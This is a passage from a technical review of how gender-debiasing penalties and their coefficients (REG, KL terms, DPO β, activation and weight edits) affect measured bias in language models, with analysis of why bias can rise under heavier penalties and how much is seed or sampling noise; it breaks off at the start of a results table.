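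For occupations, the embedding penalty cut the Wikipedia model's relevance from 40.3 per cent to 24.4 per cent at λ = 1, and raising λ to 100 hardly changed it further. If a good compromise exists for that model, it probably lies below 1, where Huang and colleagues reported no results. They also increased λ tenfold at each step, so they could easily have missed a sharp change between the values they tested. REG's fixed-window bias on news articles, for example, went from its best value to its worst between coefficients of 0.5 and 1.0.

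### Coefficients that hold debiasing back

In recent work on fine-tuning, a coefficient often multiplies a term that preserves the original model's behaviour. Raising this coefficient therefore reduces debiasing, which is the opposite of what happens when λ is raised.

In *Diagnosing the Performance Trade-off in Moral Alignment*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) debiased BERT, an older model that fills in hidden words, and Llama-3.2-1B, a small model that generates text. They fine-tuned both on news text with the gendered words swapped. To limit the damage from fine-tuning, they penalised the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new model's predicted probabilities have moved from the original model's. They tried coefficients of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 for this penalty.

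The bias test was StereoSet, which gives a model a stereotyped, an anti-stereotyped and a meaningless way to complete a text. The stereotype score is the percentage of cases in which the model ranks the stereotyped completion above the anti-stereotyped one, so 50 is ideal. Llama-3.2-1B scored 71.8 before debiasing.

With the KL term, BERT reached a satisfactory score at every coefficient, and its perplexity and its accuracy on a separate task were about the same as without the term. The term kept Llama from learning the debiasing objective, and Llama's perplexity still rose from 19 to 40. This difference is a good reason not to carry a setting over from BERT to a generative model.

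The study also found that fine-tuning BERT on news text with no gendered words could bring its stereotype score to 50. A good score from any method that heavily alters a model may therefore come from general forgetting.

*Bridging the Fairness Gap* (2025) also uses a protective term, which keeps the model's internal representations close to the originals. Removing the term notably reduced both accuracy on a sentiment task and a combined score for fairness and language ability. This shows that the term matters for that method, but not how the results change at intermediate strengths.

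### Preference optimisation and its β

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. *BiasDPO* (2024) applied it to debiasing by making the less biased answer the preferred one. The method has no separate debiasing penalty. Its loss for one pair is

−log σ(β × margin)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The margin measures how much more training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer than that of the rejected one, relative to a frozen copy of the original model.

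The coefficient β controls how far the model moves from that copy, and a smaller β usually allows a larger change. For example, when the margin reaches 10, the loss at β = 0.5 is 0.007, so more training on this pair can barely reduce it. At β = 0.1 the loss is still 0.31, so training continues to widen the margin.

*Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) uses DPO to align models on gender and sets β to 0.1 because DPO's inventors recommend that value and similar fairness studies have adopted it. Sharing a default makes studies easier to compare, but this one comes from general preference training and may not suit gender debiasing.

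*Self-Debias* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) varied the strength of a related method for several kinds of social bias. The method trains a model to prefer a corrected line of reasoning to a biased one, with β inside the preference loss and a second coefficient, α, that weights this loss against ordinary supervised training. The average score peaked at 81.7 with α = 0.25 and β = 0.1, and dropped to 80.6 under strong constraints. The model also scored 80.6 after supervised training alone, so the wrong setting could cancel the gain from the preference stage. The average combines six fairness tests with two tests of general ability, so it can't show whether bias itself increased.

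Their loss also contains a "fairness regularizer" with its own λ. This term rewards similar margins across training examples, so that easy examples do not account for all the progress. Despite its name, it does not compare social groups, so it is not a debiasing penalty in the sense that REG is.

### Direct edits to activations and weights

Editing a trained model takes much less compute than training a new one for each setting, and the most detailed recent grids come from editing methods.

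Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bi-directional Bias Attribution*, look for the values feeding Llama-3.1-8B's final layer that contribute most to biased predictions, then fix a share of them at a constant C. Their "forward" variant picks the values that most influence the model's prediction of a person's gender from a stereotyped word. The "backward" variant picks those that make its word predictions differ between men and women.

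Lin and colleagues tried four shares and five constants on StereoSet. The table gives the forward variant's stereotype scores for gender, with language scores in brackets. The language score is the percentage of cases in which the model ranks a meaningful completion above a meaningless one. The unedited model scores 77.3 (100).

| Share of values fixed | C = −2 | C = −1 | C = 0 | C = 1 | C = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
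| 10% | 68.0 (98) | 67.5 (98) | 73.4 (100) | 73.2 (99) | 68.8 (100) |
| 20% | 59.3 (92) | 68.8 (98) | 72.4 (99) | 74.2 (97) | 71.4 (93) |
| 30% | 58.2 (86) | 66.4 (98) | 78.0 (96) | 78.6 (98) | 60.9 (86) |
| 40% | 46.2 (71) | 67.7 (97) | 71.4 (98) | 68.9 (95) | 47.8 (70) |

The score falls at every step only in the first column. At C = 0, it falls to 72.4, rises to 78.0 and then drops to 71.4. But the percentages imply a test set of only 128 sentences, and the reversal amounts to 96 stereotyped choices instead of 92. With the backward variant, on a test set of the same size, the score falls at every step in four of the five columns. How evenly the edit works therefore seems to depend partly on which values it targets.

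The scores closest to 50 are in the bottom corners of the table, where the model prefers a meaningless completion about three times in ten. Lin and colleagues chose milder settings, and their main results for gender appear as cells in these grids. The search for settings and the final test therefore seem to have used the same sentences, although the paper describes separate validation and test halves.

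In *GRADIEND*, Drechsel and Herbold (2025) edit a model's weights instead. A small auxiliary network learns a direction in which to change the weights so that the model favours "he" or "she". A feature factor then selects the direction of the edit, and a learning rate scales its size. They tried every combination of 15 feature factors and 16 learning rates, which gave 240 edited versions of a model.

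The edit pushes the model towards male words if the two numbers have the same sign and towards female words if the signs differ. By design, a strong enough edit takes a model past balance and into the opposite bias. To choose a setting, Drechsel and Herbold multiply scores for language ability, balance between the two genders and the total probability of gendered words. The last score excludes models that treat "he" and "she" equally only because they hardly ever predict either. In BERT, moderate settings formed what they call a "safe region", while stronger edits could damage language ability. The other models behaved similarly overall.

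*DebiasRAG* (2026) also has a λ, but it debiases through retrieved text without any training. Its results improved as λ increased. This is little evidence about how penalties behave, because this λ is not weighed against a language-modelling loss.

### Two parallels from outside language modelling

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one that tested BERT and Llama, present a debiasing penalty with a clear turning point in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*. They trained classifiers on tables of personal data and on images. The penalty measures the distance between the distributions of predictions for two groups, such as women and men, and a coefficient α sets its weight.

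On Adult, a standard dataset for predicting income from census records, a classifier without the penalty had a gap of 16.5 percentage points between its positive prediction rates for men and women. In the tuning experiment, the gap was 6.7 points at α = 0.01 and 2.8 at α = 0.05 when a second coefficient, for general regularisation, was at its lowest value. Fairness was best at 0.05 and markedly worse at 0.1, so a search that went straight from 0.01 to 0.1 would have skipped the best setting tested. The group describes the trade-off as smooth over most of the range, which is consistent with a sharp change at the upper end.

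*LightFair* (2025) debiases the image generator Stable Diffusion using one loss for each of two measures of gender bias and a third to preserve the meaning of prompts. Weighting one bias loss too heavily made the other bias measure worse, and weighting the third loss too heavily made debiasing less effective. Neither study involves a model that writes text, but they show that a turning point is not limited to REG or to recurrent networks.

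### Where the response is smooth, and where it is unknown

The response depends on what a setting multiplies, so the table separates penalties on bias from the rest.

| Setting | Source | Penalty on bias? | Effect of increasing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| REG, λ | Bordia and Bowman | Yes | Turns back; the direction can depend on the context window |
| Gender-equalising loss, λ | Qian and colleagues | Yes | Nearly smooth, then level |
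| Hidden-state distances, λ | Huang and colleagues | Yes | Bias typically falls, and so does relevance |
| Cauchy-Schwarz penalty, α | Yezi Liu and colleagues | Yes, in classifiers | Improves, then turns back |
| KL term | Guangliang Liu and colleagues | No | Little effect in BERT; the term blocks debiasing in Llama |
| Preference loss, α and β | Feng and colleagues | No | Average score peaks, then drops |
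| Fixed activations | Lin and colleagues | No | Uneven in one variant, mostly smooth in the other |
| Weight edit | Drechsel and Herbold | No | Passes through balance into the opposite bias |

Sweeps of REG or the gender-equalising loss in a current large language model are hard to find, as are sweeps of β in standard DPO for gender debiasing. One likely reason is cost, since each value of a training coefficient requires another training run. Guangliang Liu and colleagues limited their study to models of up to a billion parameters because of cost, and Lin and colleagues cite the expense of fine-tuning as a reason for editing activations instead. The detailed evidence on how the effects of gender penalties change with λ in models that generate text still comes mainly from the recurrent networks of 2019.

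## Why can measured bias rise when the penalty is made heavier?

If training always found the best possible model, the value of the debiasing penalty could never rise with λ. So when measured bias rises with λ in the REG sweeps, either training missed the best model, the bias measure responds to something other than the penalty, or the rise is due to chance.

### What perfect training would guarantee

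Let L be a model's language-modelling loss on the training text and R its penalty before multiplication by λ. Take two coefficients, λ₁ and a larger λ₂. Model 1 has the lowest possible total loss at λ₁, and model 2 has the lowest at λ₂. Model 2 therefore cannot beat model 1 at λ₁, and model 1 cannot beat model 2 at λ₂:

L₁ + λ₁R₁ ≤ L₂ + λ₁R₂

L₂ + λ₂R₂ ≤ L₁ + λ₂R₁

Adding the two inequalities cancels the language-modelling losses, and the rest rearranges to

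(λ₂ − λ₁)(R₂ − R₁) ≤ 0

The first factor is positive, so R₂ cannot be larger than R₁. The first inequality then gives L₁ ≤ L₂, so a heavier penalty cannot improve prediction of the training text either. (Perplexity on unseen text can still improve, as it did in some of the REG runs.)

The proof holds for any type of model. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018) works through a case with an exact solution, in which an institution sets acceptance rates for two groups and is penalised for the difference between them. As λ grows from zero, the best policy moves from the one without a fairness constraint towards equal rates.

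Training a neural network gives no such exact solution. The loss is non-convex, meaning it can have many separate low points, and *fairret* (2023) notes that adding a fairness requirement to a classifier does not change this. The proof can be extended to imperfect training. If the two runs' total losses exceed their lowest possible values by a combined ε, the penalty can rise by at most ε/(λ₂ − λ₁). With ε = 0.02, this limit is 0.1 between coefficients of 0.8 and 1.0, but 2.2 between 0.001 and 0.01. Small training failures can therefore cause large reversals when the two coefficients are close together.

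Even perfect training guarantees nothing about a separate bias measure. Suppose only three models were possible:

| Model | L | R | Measured bias | Total at λ = 0.05 | Total at λ = 0.5 | Total at λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.10 | 0.30 | 0.70 | **4.115** | 4.25 | 4.70 |
| B | 4.12 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 4.125 | **4.17** | 4.32 |
| C | 4.20 | 0.02 | 0.80 | 4.201 | 4.21 | **4.24** |

The lowest total in each column is in bold. As λ increases, training selects A, then B, then C. The penalty falls each time, as it must, but measured bias first falls and then rises above its starting point.

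Bordia and Bowman reported three bias measures and perplexity for each coefficient, but not the value of the penalty itself. Those values would show whether REG training failed to reduce the penalty or reduced it in a way that the bias measures do not capture.

### Could the training steps have been too large?

With the published settings, REG training might have missed the minimum by overshooting it. If the gender subspace stays fixed, the penalty alone multiplies a neutral word's gender component by 1 − 2 × learning rate × λ at each training step. Bordia and Bowman used a learning rate of 30. At λ = 0.01 the factor is 0.4, so the component shrinks quickly. At λ = 0.1 the factor is −5, which would put the word on the opposite side of neutral and five times as far away. At any λ above about 0.033, the penalty alone would push words away from neutral.

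Developers of recurrent networks usually cap the size of the gradient, which limits how far each step can go. Qian and colleagues used a cap of 0.25 with a learning rate of 20. With a cap, the gender components could swing back and forth without growing indefinitely, and a large penalty would account for most of each step, leaving less for language modelling.

The results only partly fit this account. On the Penn Treebank and WikiText-2, fixed-window bias was lowest at λ = 0.01, which is below the threshold, but on the news articles it was lowest at λ = 0.5, which is far above it. Perplexity on the Penn Treebank was also almost the same at λ = 1.0 as without debiasing, so training did not become unstable there. Logging the penalty during training would settle whether the account is correct.

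### From an input embedding to a word count

REG penalises the input embeddings of neutral words, but the bias measures count words in generated text. The model produces this text by passing the input embeddings through three recurrent layers and a separate set of output embeddings, then sampling each word at random.

REG has no direct influence on some of those counts. The symmetrical context window counts "nurse" and "she" equally in either order. If "nurse" comes first, its penalised input embedding affects the probability of "she". If "she" comes first, the network predicts "nurse" using the input embedding of "she", a gendered word, and the output embedding of "nurse", and REG penalises neither.

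Qian and colleagues ran REG in their own model with a tuned coefficient and measured both directions. The table compares that run with the lightest version of their gender-equalising loss. Percentages are changes from the model without debiasing.

| Measure | No debiasing | REG | Gender-equalising loss, λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding bias | 0.528 | 0.373 (−29%) | 0.077 (−85%) |
| Gendered word after an occupation | 1.447 | 1.861 (+29%) | 0.111 (−92%) |
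| Occupation after a gendered word | 97.8 | 108.7 (+11%) | 9.3 (−90%) |
| Conditional co-occurrence bias | 0.282 | 0.329 (+17%) | 0.245 (−13%) |
| Co-occurrence bias | 0.531 | 0.381 (−28%) | 0.492 (−7%) |

The embedding measure takes the distance from an occupation to a male word and to its female counterpart, and adds up the differences. It is the measure closest to what REG penalises, and it fell. Both template measures rose, as did the co-occurrence measure that adjusts for how often the text mentions each gender. The unadjusted measure fell, probably because the text mentioned men and women almost equally often: the ratio of male to female words went from 1.415 to 1.028. (The third row cannot be an average log-ratio, as the printed formula has it, because 97.8 would imply an impossible difference in probability. Only its relative changes are usable.)

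This is the most direct published evidence that REG can reduce the quantity it penalises while bias in the output increases. But it comes from one reported run, and Qian and colleagues do not say which measure they used to choose the coefficient.

Classifiers have the same problem. *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) examines penalties meant to equalise acceptance rates between groups. Gradient training cannot use these rates directly, because each decision jumps abruptly from no to yes, so researchers substitute a smooth function of each person's score. Suppose one group's scores are 3, −1, −1 and −1, the other's are −3, 1, 1 and 1, and anyone above zero is accepted. The average score is zero in both groups, so a penalty on the difference between averages is also zero, even though the acceptance rates are 25 and 75 per cent.

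Yao and colleagues call this mismatch the surrogate-fairness gap. They find it tends to be larger when the substitute function has no upper limit, because a few extreme scores can then outweigh the rest. REG has no upper limit and squares each word's component, so a word with a component of 2 counts as much as 100 words with components of 0.2. The average bias score μ gives every word the same weight. Training can therefore greatly reduce REG by correcting a few extreme words while leaving most of the vocabulary unchanged.

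### Lowering the penalty by shrinking the embeddings

REG, as printed, can also fall without any change in the model's bias. Suppose that training multiplies all the input embeddings by 0.1 and the first-layer weights applied to them by 10. The penalty falls by 99 per cent, but the network computes exactly what it did before, so its text and perplexity stay the same. The gender subspace and the angles between words don't change either, because scaling all the embeddings equally preserves their directions.

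Strictly speaking, the total loss has no minimum at any λ above zero while any neutral word still leans towards one gender, because shrinking the embeddings further always lowers the loss. In practice, training ends long before the embeddings get close to zero length, and any separate penalty on the size of the weights would also limit the shrinking. A falling REG value is still poor evidence of debiasing unless the embeddings have stayed about the same length. The same is true of the embedding measure in the table, since shrinking all the embeddings also shrinks the distances between them.

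Measuring each word by its angle to the gender subspace would prevent training from lowering the penalty merely by shortening the word vectors. Bordia and Bowman at one point describe their aim as minimising cosine similarity, which depends only on angles, but their formula does not correct for vector length.

*Fair and Accurate Regression* (2024) reports a related problem in classifiers. Some fairness constraints produced models whose scores were close to zero for many people, so a slight disturbance could change many decisions. These models looked fair on the training data but did poorly on new data.

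### Gender that survives projection

Even if training removed the penalised component completely, without any shrinking, gender would still be recoverable from the embeddings, according to Gonen and Goldberg (2019) in *Lipstick on a Pig*. They tested the "hard" correction from the 2016 work on word embeddings, which corresponds to an extremely heavy penalty, and GN-GloVe, which changes the training loss to concentrate gender information in one coordinate that users can then discard.

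"Lipstick on a Pig" (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) argues that projection changes how words relate to "he" and "she" but hardly changes how neutral words relate to each other. "Nurse" is no longer closer to female words than to male ones, but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". The paper measures this by calculating the percentage of each word's nearest neighbours that leaned male before debiasing. Across the vocabulary, this percentage correlated with the word's own original bias at 0.741 before projection and 0.686 afterwards.

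They also took the 500 most male-leaning and 500 most female-leaning words and clustered them into two groups using only their embeddings. The groups matched the original leanings for 99.9 per cent of the words before the correction and 92.5 per cent after it, where chance would give about 50. In a third test, they trained a classifier on 1,000 strongly biased words to predict which way 4,000 others had originally leaned. Its accuracy fell only from 98.25 to 88.88 per cent after the correction, and from 98.65 to 96.53 per cent for GN-GloVe.

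The grouping and classification tests use the words with the strongest bias, so the percentages would be lower for a typical word. The neighbour correlation is a better guide because it covers the whole reduced vocabulary. All three tests concern stand-alone embeddings, but they imply that under REG, a recurrent network that receives "nurse" with no gender component can still learn that words of this kind tend to occur near "she", since doing so lowers the language-modelling loss. This explains why bias persists under a heavy penalty, but not why it would rise above its original level.

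Researchers have since disputed whether bias inside a model predicts bias in its output. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) found that results on a standard embedding test did not correlate with errors in two applications. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) notes that earlier studies attributed such results to mismatched metrics and noisy data, and finds with matched metrics that bias does carry over. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) describes the evidence as mixed.

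In *Alignment Reduces Expressed but Not Encoded Gender Bias*, Bouchouchi, Laugel and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest recent evidence for a link between gender in a model's hidden states and gender in its output. They gave language models neutral openings such as "My friend is a nurse" and measured gender in both the hidden states and the completions for the same prompts. The two measures were strongly correlated for professions and sports. The researchers then removed the gender direction from the hidden states at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B as it generated text. On a scale from 0 to 1, the difference in how the model gendered the professions fell from 0.44 to 0.08.

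This result is compatible with Gonen and Goldberg's, because a classifier may still recover a word's original leaning from other directions even if the model relies mainly on one direction to choose between "he" and "she". Unlike REG, the intervention acts at every layer, including the last, so later layers can do little to restore what it removes.

Bouchouchi and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on more than 12,000 examples chosen to reduce gender bias. The male lean of "electrician" in short completions fell from 0.90 to 0.17, but the hidden states still encoded gender, and the bias returned when a prompt asked for a description in the style of the 1950s. In bedtime stories, fine-tuning did not reduce bias. Whether the method appears to work therefore depends on whether researchers test it on short completions or on stories.

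### A subspace that moves during training

REG also differs from the hard correction in using a gender subspace that changes during training. Bordia and Bowman recalculate the subspace at each step, so the penalty can fall when only the embeddings of the gendered words have changed.

In the earlier two-dimensional example of REG, the half-differences were (2, 1) and (1, 2), which gave a gender direction of (0.71, 0.71) and a penalty of 6.5 before multiplication by λ. If training moved the gendered words so that the half-differences became (2, −1) and (1, −2), the gender direction would turn to (0.71, −0.71). The penalty would fall to 4.5 even though "doctor", "nurse" and "table" had not moved. Such a large turn is unlikely in practice, but a subspace in 400 dimensions has many more ways to turn.

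Bordia and Bowman do not say whether they also re-choose k, the number of directions in the subspace. If they do, the penalty can jump when the first direction's share of the variation falls from 51 to 49 per cent, because the penalty then covers a second direction too. In the example, including both directions would raise the penalty from 6.5 to 11 even if no word vector moved.

They also don't say whether the gradient accounts for the subspace's rotation. If the code treats the subspace as fixed within each step and then recalculates it, a step that lowers the penalty for the old subspace may raise it for the new one. In that case, training isn't minimising the total loss, and the proof's guarantee doesn't apply.

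No study has directly tested how much this matters for REG. GN-GloVe also re-estimates its gender direction during training, but its results do not isolate the effect. The classifier recovered more gender information from GN-GloVe than from the hard-corrected embeddings, while the grouping algorithm recovered less.

### Over-correction and thinner text

A heavy penalty might also push words past neutral to the opposite gender. The form of the penalty doesn't explain this, since it is lowest when a word's gender component is zero and increases equally on both sides. If REG reverses a word's lean, the cause must be something else, such as overly large steps, changes to the rest of the network or chance. Drechsel and Herbold's weight edit, by contrast, can overshoot by design.

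Reversals can raise measured bias because μ ignores the sign of a word's score. In WikiText-2, "performances" scores 1.02 without debiasing, −0.20 at λ = 0.01 and −1.80 at λ = 1.0. It therefore counts as nearly neutral at the lower coefficient, but as more biased at the higher one than it was without debiasing.

Bordia and Bowman list scores for 86 words from the news articles. None of these words has reversed its gender bias at λ = 0.1 or 0.5, but 23 have at 0.8. At 1.0, 23 of the 78 words that still have a score have reversed. This matches the rise in μ at the upper end of that sweep. However, Bordia and Bowman say they picked the words for their sample passages partly because those words showed a prominent debiasing effect. If they picked the appendix words the same way, that selection would have excluded reversals at the lower coefficients.

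The negative slopes at λ = 1.0 on the Penn Treebank and WikiText-2 are weaker evidence of over-correction than they seem, because both appear only with the infinite window. With the fixed window, the slopes for the same generated texts are positive, so the usual associations still hold within ten words of a gendered word.

Some of the rise may come from changes in the text. Across WikiText-2 and the news articles, 13 of the 120 listed words have no score at λ = 1.0, compared with one at any lower coefficient. A word gets a score only if it appears near both male and female words, so these words had probably become rare in such contexts. Rare words tend to have larger scores, positive or negative, because a few chance occurrences can make the ratio very uneven. The sample passages at λ = 1.0 are poor (one begins "the ankle follows a worker"), but those from the undebiased model are hardly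 coherent either.

Current models can also over-correct, though the evidence doesn't come from varying a coefficient. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) tested stereotypes in several task formats, using a score where 0.5 is roughly neutral. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.156 on question answering, a strong lean against the stereotype, which the study attributes more to the test format than to what the model has learned. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) found that models that describe images encoded florists and nurses as female internally, but often called them male when they had to choose.

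### A penalty that nearly matches its measure

The gender-equalising loss is much closer to one of the measures used to judge it, the occupation score of Qian and colleagues. The two differ only in the contexts they use, which is probably why the score drops almost to zero at very small coefficients.

The other measures respond in roughly the expected order. At λ = 0.01, the three measures based on probabilities or embeddings have fallen far more than the two based on generated text. Embedding bias drops sharply even though the loss does not penalise embeddings, probably because training the model to treat "he" and "she" alike brings their embeddings together. Every occupation would then be equally far from both, even if "nurse" had not moved away from "receptionist".

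These results suggest that measured bias may respond more erratically to λ the less directly a penalty acts on what the bias measure tests. The contrast between REG and the gender-equalising loss supports this hypothesis, but the two sweeps used different models and corpora. Two other results count against it. The hidden-state penalties of Huang and colleagues act only indirectly on the sentiment of the finished text, yet bias typically fell as λ rose. With the Cauchy-Schwarz penalty, bias rose again at high coefficients, even though that penalty acts directly on a classifier's predictions.

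A proper test would apply several penalties to the same model and corpus, including one on output probabilities, one on hidden states and one on input embeddings. Their coefficients are not comparable, so the researchers could choose values of λ that raise the language-modelling loss by the same amounts for each penalty. They would repeat every setting with several seeds and record the value of the penalty, the template scores and the co-occurrence bias. They would also need to rank the penalties by distance from each bias measure before running the test, for example by how weakly each penalty correlates with the measure across models trained without debiasing. If they ranked them afterwards, they could label a penalty distant just because its results were erratic.

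*Minimax Group Fairness* (2020) gives a small example of the required comparison. For classifiers that predict whether a bank's customers will take out a deposit, it plots the trade-off between overall error and the worst-off group's error, first using the training loss and then using the share of wrong predictions. The training-loss curve is smooth, as theory predicts for a convex loss, and the other curve has a similar shape. In the proposed experiment, the hypothesis predicts that the penalty's own curve will fall steadily for all three methods, while the curves for co-occurrence bias will become more uneven from the output penalty to the embedding penalty. If averaging over seeds made all the bias curves equally smooth, the hypothesis would be wrong.

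Three further versions of REG would help separate the possible causes. One would fix the subspace after an initial period of ordinary training, one would use angles in place of raw embeddings, and one would apply the penalty at every layer. If fixing the subspace alone removed the reversals, for instance, the likely cause would be the subspace's movement during training.

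## How much of the fluctuation is chance?

Chance could explain many of the smaller differences in results between coefficients in the 2019 sweeps, but probably not the largest ones. The published tables give one figure per setting without a margin of error, so the evidence has to come from studies that repeated their experiments.

Chance affects a bias score in three ways. A different training seed produces a different model, a different batch of generated text changes the word counts, and a different set of test sentences changes a benchmark score. Generating more text or writing more test sentences does not reduce the effect of the training seed.

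### Gender bias in 25 copies of BERT

Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, trained BERT 25 times on the same data with the same settings, changing only the seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples. They used each model to build systems that work out whom a pronoun refers to, and tested these on sentences about 60 occupations. Their bias score is the correlation across occupations between a system's gender lean and US statistics on the gender of people in each job. A score of 0 means that the two are unrelated.

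The score ranged from 0.1 to 0.7 depending on the pretraining seed. Accuracy on the same sentences hardly varied, at 62.6 per cent plus or minus 1.2 points.

Sellam and colleagues then debiased each model by training it for another 50,000 steps on text with randomly swapped pronouns. The average score fell from 0.423 to 0.261. To test this difference, they resampled their seeds and occupations 1,000 times, with repeats allowed, and recalculated it each time. The debiased models had the higher average in about one draw in 1,000 (p = 0.001).

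This comparison is convincing because it measures each debiased model against the model it started from. The debiased scores ranged from 0.0 to 0.4, so a researcher who compared one ordinary model with one unrelated debiased model could have found scores of 0.1 and 0.4 and concluded that the method quadruples bias, or found 0.7 and 0.0 and concluded that it eliminates it.

Twenty-five new models trained from scratch on the swapped text averaged 0.192, compared with 0.256 for the shorter treatment. This improvement was statistically significant when the team resampled only the seeds (p = 0.005), but not when they also resampled the occupations (p = 0.132). The test had only 60 occupations, which was too few to establish the improvement even with 25 training runs.

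Scores for single words are even less stable. Tang and Jiang (2022), in *Gender Biases Unexpectedly Fluctuate in the Pre-training Stage of Masked Language Models*, used five of these BERT runs. They gave the model a blank followed by "is a nurse", "is a lawyer" and so on for 923 professions, and divided the probability of "he" by that of "she". They averaged each profession's ratio over many checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from the second half of training, but the ratios from two seeds still correlated at only about 0.60, so one run's scores predict only about 36 per cent of the variation in another's.

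The ratios also kept changing within a run after the loss had levelled off. In RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, the standard deviation over late checkpoints ranged from 21 to 95 per cent of the mean, depending on the profession. Ratios for rare professions were no more volatile than those for common ones.

These are probabilities from templates, not counts from generated text, but they are a reason to distrust the single-word scores in Bordia and Bowman's appendix. Some of the words that changed direction as λ rose might also have changed direction if the model had been retrained at the same λ.

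### Fairness can vary when accuracy does not

The order of the training data may matter more than the starting weights. Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, tested the two separately in small networks, most of which predicted from census data whether someone has a high income. Their fairness measure averages the gaps between men and women in true positives and in false positives. They trained 50 networks with the same data order but different starting weights, and another 50 with the same starting weights but different orders.

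Fairness rose and fell almost together across runs that saw the training data in the same order, with an average correlation of 0.94. The correlation was 0.04 across runs that shared the same starting weights. Predictions were least stable for the smallest group, women with high incomes, where almost twice as many predictions changed late in training as in any other group. Fairness varied widely even with debiasing methods, including one that adds a fairness term to the loss.

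Giving every run in a sweep the same data order might therefore remove much of the noise. Nobody has shown that this works for language models, or that the effect of a given order stays the same when λ changes.

Ganesh and colleagues also suggest that measuring several checkpoints from a single run could replace many training runs, which would take less compute. They found that the spread of fairness scores over the late epochs (passes through the data) of one run closely matched the spread over 200 runs. The BERT results are a reason for caution. If checkpoints from one run captured all the variation between runs, averaging over them should have brought the five seeds closer together than 0.60.

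*Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy, 2026) studies a larger system, a two-billion-parameter speech-recognition model fine-tuned on 460 hours of recordings. It compares error rates between groups of speakers at five levels of audio compression, from 168 units per ten seconds of speech down to 63, with six seeds at the standard level.

The random seed produced a larger spread than compression on 23 of 30 combinations of demographic category and fairness measure. In a balanced set of nine runs, the seed accounted for 85.3 per cent of the variation in the gap between ethnic groups, and compression for 8.3 per cent. For the gender gap, however, compression accounted for 87.5 per cent and the seed for 9.4 per cent. The seed's share of the variation in the gender gap was 52.5 per cent in an unbalanced set of 12 runs.

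With 960 hours of more varied recordings, the seed was the main source of variation in only 6 of the 30 combinations. Seed noise measured in one training setup is therefore a poor guide to seed noise in another.

Ginjala and colleagues also show why a larger test set cannot replace repeated training. They expanded their accent test from 2,333 recordings to 8,998, which made the margin of error for a single model nine times narrower. The standard deviation across seeds barely changed, falling from 1.273 to 1.219.

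On held-out recordings similar to the training data, the six seeds differed by only 0.04 percentage points in error rate, but on a more varied collection they differed by 8.57. Ordinary validation would therefore have missed the larger difference. In the REG sweeps, perplexity is similarly stable while bias varies widely. Since changing the seed can produce the same pattern, stable perplexity is not evidence that λ caused the changes in bias.

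### The noise floor in co-occurrence counts

Counting words in generated text adds an error that raises the average score. Suppose a word with no gender lean has n gendered neighbours, each equally likely to be male or female. The female share of those neighbours has a mean of one half and a standard deviation of 1/(2√n). Near one half, the log-ratio changes four times as much as the share, so its standard deviation is about 2/√n.

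The average over words ignores the sign of each score, so positive and negative errors do not cancel. For a normal distribution, the mean absolute value is about 0.8 times the standard deviation, which gives a noise floor of

1.6/√n

A perfectly neutral word with 20 gendered neighbours therefore scores about 0.36 on average.

For example, suppose gendered words make up 2 per cent of a text and the window covers ten words on each side. Each occurrence of a word then has 0.4 gendered neighbours on average. Bordia and Bowman generated a million words for each model, so a word that occurs 50 times in that text would have 20 gendered neighbours. At the same rate, it would have 100 in the five million words that Qian and colleagues generated. Gendered words also cluster, since a passage about one woman may contain "she" many times, so the true noise is larger than the formula implies.

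Noise and real bias combine as the sum of their squares. The table shows the effect if the real scores are normally distributed with an average size of 0.30.

| Gendered neighbours per word | Score if every word is neutral | Score if real bias is 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| 40 | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| 400 | 0.08 | 0.31 |

If a coefficient makes the model use gendered words half as often, so that a typical word has 20 gendered neighbours instead of 40, measured bias rises by 19 per cent with no change in real bias. Fixed-window μ rises by about as much at λ = 1.0 on the Penn Treebank and the news articles. Leaving out rare words reduces the measured bias that comes from chance but does not eliminate it.

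This problem has little effect on the slope β. Random error in the generated scores scatters the points above and below the fitted line without tilting it. Error in the training-text scores flattens the line, but by the same amount at every λ. If gendered words became rarer at λ = 1.0, μ would therefore rise while β stayed about the same. The fixed-window results look much like this on all three corpora. The words that lost their scores at λ = 1.0 also suggest that gendered words became rarer.

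To explain the whole increase in μ on the news articles, though, the number of gendered neighbours per word would have to halve, from about 20 to 10. Bordia and Bowman do not report these counts, but anyone who still has the generated text could check them without training a model.

The noise floor shifts the average score, but that average would hardly change if the same model generated a second batch of text. With 5,000 words at 20 neighbours each, errors in individual words would move it by only about 0.004, or somewhat more with clustering. The scores of single words vary much more between batches. A neutral word with 20 neighbours will score between −0.9 and 0.9 in 95 per cent of batches, so a second batch could reverse the apparent lean of many words in the appendix.

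### How much can a benchmark score move?

Newer studies more often use benchmarks with a fixed set of sentences, where the main sampling error comes from the choice of sentences. A bootstrap can estimate this error by repeatedly drawing a new test set from the existing sentences and recalculating the score.

Drechsel and Herbold reported intervals for their weight edit and for several other debiasing methods. On StereoSet, where 50 is ideal, the intervals extend about 1.9 points to either side of the score. Their edit moved the smaller BERT model from 61.24 to 60.49, well within that margin, and the larger one from 61.26 to 55.65, well outside it. Researchers who tested only one of these models could have concluded either that the edit had a clear effect or that it did not, depending on which model they used.

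The table gives results for RoBERTa, which scored 66.80 ± 1.88 before debiasing. The last four methods remove gender information from the model's internal representations.

| Method | Stereotype score | Interval separate from the original's? |
|---|---|---|
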